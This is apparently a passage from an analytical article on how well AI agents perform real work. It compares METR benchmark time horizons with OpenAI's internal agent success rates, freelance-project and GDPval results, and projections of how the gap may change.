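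But the mix of tasks could also make progress look faster than it is. OpenAI warns in its update that changes in what staff delegate may explain part of the gain. Technical help and monitoring training runs both became noticeably more common uses of agents between January and August, and agents do especially well at both. OpenAI's researchers ran 11 times as much agent work in October as in May, so the tasks they delegated had almost certainly changed.

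Naam acknowledges that METR and *AI 2027* had both warned that benchmark times might not match real ones. A gap between the two therefore doesn't refute them, but a gap that kept widening would be a serious problem for any forecast based on METR's trend.

### A constant gap or a widening one

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons on real tasks double every four months, as they do on benchmarks, agents at OpenAI will reach today's benchmark-based horizon in about 20 months. If they double every seven months, it will take about three years. Performance on real work would lag behind performance on benchmarks, but most of today's benchmark performance would carry over by 2030.

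The table starts from Naam's 16 minutes in October 2026 and applies three rates of growth.

| Doubling time on real tasks | 80% horizon at end of 2027 | 80% horizon at end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months, so the gap stays constant | 3 hours | 193 hours, or almost five working weeks |
| 7 months | 1.1 hours | 11.5 hours |
| 19 months | 27 minutes | 1.1 hours |

Which of these happens depends on why the gap exists. If real tasks are just harder by a fixed factor, for example because experts take less time than the people in METR's tests, an improvement in models lengthens both horizons by the same proportion, so the gap stays constant in relative terms.

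If real work needs something that models aren't getting better at, the gap between their benchmark results and their performance on real work widens. For example, if one task in four at every length depended on judging what a colleague really wants, and agents always got this wrong, they could become perfect at everything else and still succeed only 75% of the time. They would then have no 80% horizon, which is the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time.

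Another year of data should help a lot. By October 2027, the 80% horizon at OpenAI would reach about two hours if the gap stays constant, or about 25 minutes at the slow rate. A fair comparison would require OpenAI to keep a fixed set of old requests, with the code and data as they were at the time, and run each new model on them. People would also need to grade a sample without knowing which model did the work. Seven months of figures on a changing set of tasks can't support a forecast for 2030, and OpenAI also changed its method between September and November.

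### Work with a clear score and work without one

Some real tasks are easier for agents to learn than others. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. This is real research, but an idea's success is measured by training time. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR let each model spend up to $10,000, starting from a version that contestants had already improved 78 times.

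GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when checked. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR then calculated the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. For the best agent, this was $3,300, enough to pay a person for 22 hours. The agent was better value only below that amount.

The 22-hour and 16-minute figures are far apart, but they measure different things. In the speedrun, an agent can try many ideas and keep what works, while OpenAI's classifier checks whether an agent completed a particular request. METR also says its figure for human effort is very uncertain. Still, the speedrun result suggests that agents can do real research that would take a person days when they can easily check their own progress.

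METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tests of work that is harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Princeton reliability tests, welcomed the change in testing and said the weak results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him.

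These results cover only two kinds of judgement, and one round of tests can't show a trend. But they do fit how developers train models, since it is hard to write a reward for choosing a good research question.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further and argues that METR's original benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. It relies on METR's own list of differences between the benchmark's tasks and real work. For example, agents in the benchmark don't have to work with or compete against others, and few tasks penalize a single mistake or require an agent to use a scarce resource well. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) adds that goals at work often change partway through a project.

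Those are good reasons to expect a gap. But "almost nothing" is too strong, because success on OpenAI's own tasks rose a great deal while benchmark scores were rising.

### Whole projects for paying clients

Evidence from outside the AI companies is more discouraging. The Remote Labor Index, developed by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, video editing, game development and jewellery design. Evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a client would pay for the agent's version.

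HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* reports that the best agent in late 2025 completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard. By mid-2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 4.17%, or about one project in 24. METR estimated that the same model would succeed half the time on test tasks that take human experts about 12 hours.

Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who worked on the index at Scale AI, says that agents can often do parts of a project but rarely all of it. An agent has to understand the brief, complete each part, and assemble the parts into something coherent. If it did each of these three steps correctly 35% of the time, independently, it would finish about 4% of projects. Doubling each rate to 70% would raise that to 34%. So agents can get much better at the parts while the score stays low, and the score may rise quickly later, though Sehwag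 doesn't expect a sudden jump.

The rise from 2.5% to 4.17% is too small to show a trend. If the odds of success nevertheless kept rising by the same proportion every six months, the best agent would reach 50% around mid-2029. A result for the models released since the summer would be a much better guide than this extrapolation.

OpenAI's GDPval, another test of professional work, gave almost the opposite impression. It covers 44 occupations, with tasks designed by people who have an average of 14 years' experience. Expert graders compare model and human work without knowing which is which. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, Claude Opus 4.1 came close to human performance in autumn 2025, and the share of comparisons OpenAI's models won rose from roughly 10% to 35% in a year.

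Both tests use realistic work, but GDPval gives the model a clear brief and all the files it needs. Models did less well in occupations where people build up context over time or have to work out what a client means. That suggests employers can make some real work more like the benchmark by writing better instructions and collecting the relevant files first. This takes effort, and in some jobs most of the work is figuring out what the instructions should be.

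### Useful work from agents that often fail

Even at these success rates, OpenAI's agents can save researchers time. Suppose a researcher needs three hours for a task and 20 minutes to check an agent's attempt, and does the task herself whenever the agent fails. With March's success rate of 23%, she saves an average of 21 minutes per task. With October's 46%, she saves 63 minutes, so doubling the success rate nearly triples the time saved.

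That helps explain why OpenAI's researchers value such unreliable agents highly. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers would choose the newest internal model over a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. The researchers may be biased because they work for a company that sells agents, but they also know better than most people how often the agents fail.

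Saving time on individual tasks doesn't speed up research as a whole by the same amount. If agents did half of a researcher's work instantly and perfectly, she would get twice as much done, because the other half would take as long as before. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their time on the work that is hardest to automate, which currently includes choosing what to study. High-level planning is a tiny part of what its agents produce. Staff credited people with most of the main ideas behind its latest models, although some who worked on pre-training said they had developed ideas with an agent.
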